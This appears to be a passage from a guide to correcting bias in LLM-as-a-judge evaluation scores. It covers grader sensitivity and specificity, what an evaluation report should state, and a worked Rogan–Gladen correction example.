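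This version compares acceptance rates, so false positives and false negatives can cancel out, as they can in a raw score. To separate them, an evaluator can include the human label as a predictor of the grader's verdict, which gives the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each tested model. A Bayesian model can also pull estimates for small groups towards the overall average. This reduces noise but can understate a real bias against a model that has few labels.

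### What to report

Readers need enough detail to judge a correction and to redo it if they disagree with it. A report should state:

- the grader's name and exact version, its full prompt, and its settings, including how the software extracts answers and handles missing verdicts
- the raw score for each tested model, with the number of responses
- the number of human labels, how the evaluator sampled the responses for labelling, and which models wrote them
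- sensitivity, specificity and J for each tested model, with confidence intervals
- the corrected score, the method, and the sources of uncertainty that its interval includes
- for a comparison, whether the models shared error rates, and the evidence that those rates were equal

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* adds that when J is low or differs between models, evaluators should make a weaker claim and should not pick the estimator that gives the most favourable result.

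For the worked example, the entry could read, "The raw score was 81.5% on 1,000 problems (95% interval 79% to 84%). The grader's sensitivity was 180/200 and its specificity was 95/100, both measured on this model's responses. The Rogan–Gladen corrected score was 90% (95% interval 85% to 96%, including uncertainty in the error rates)."
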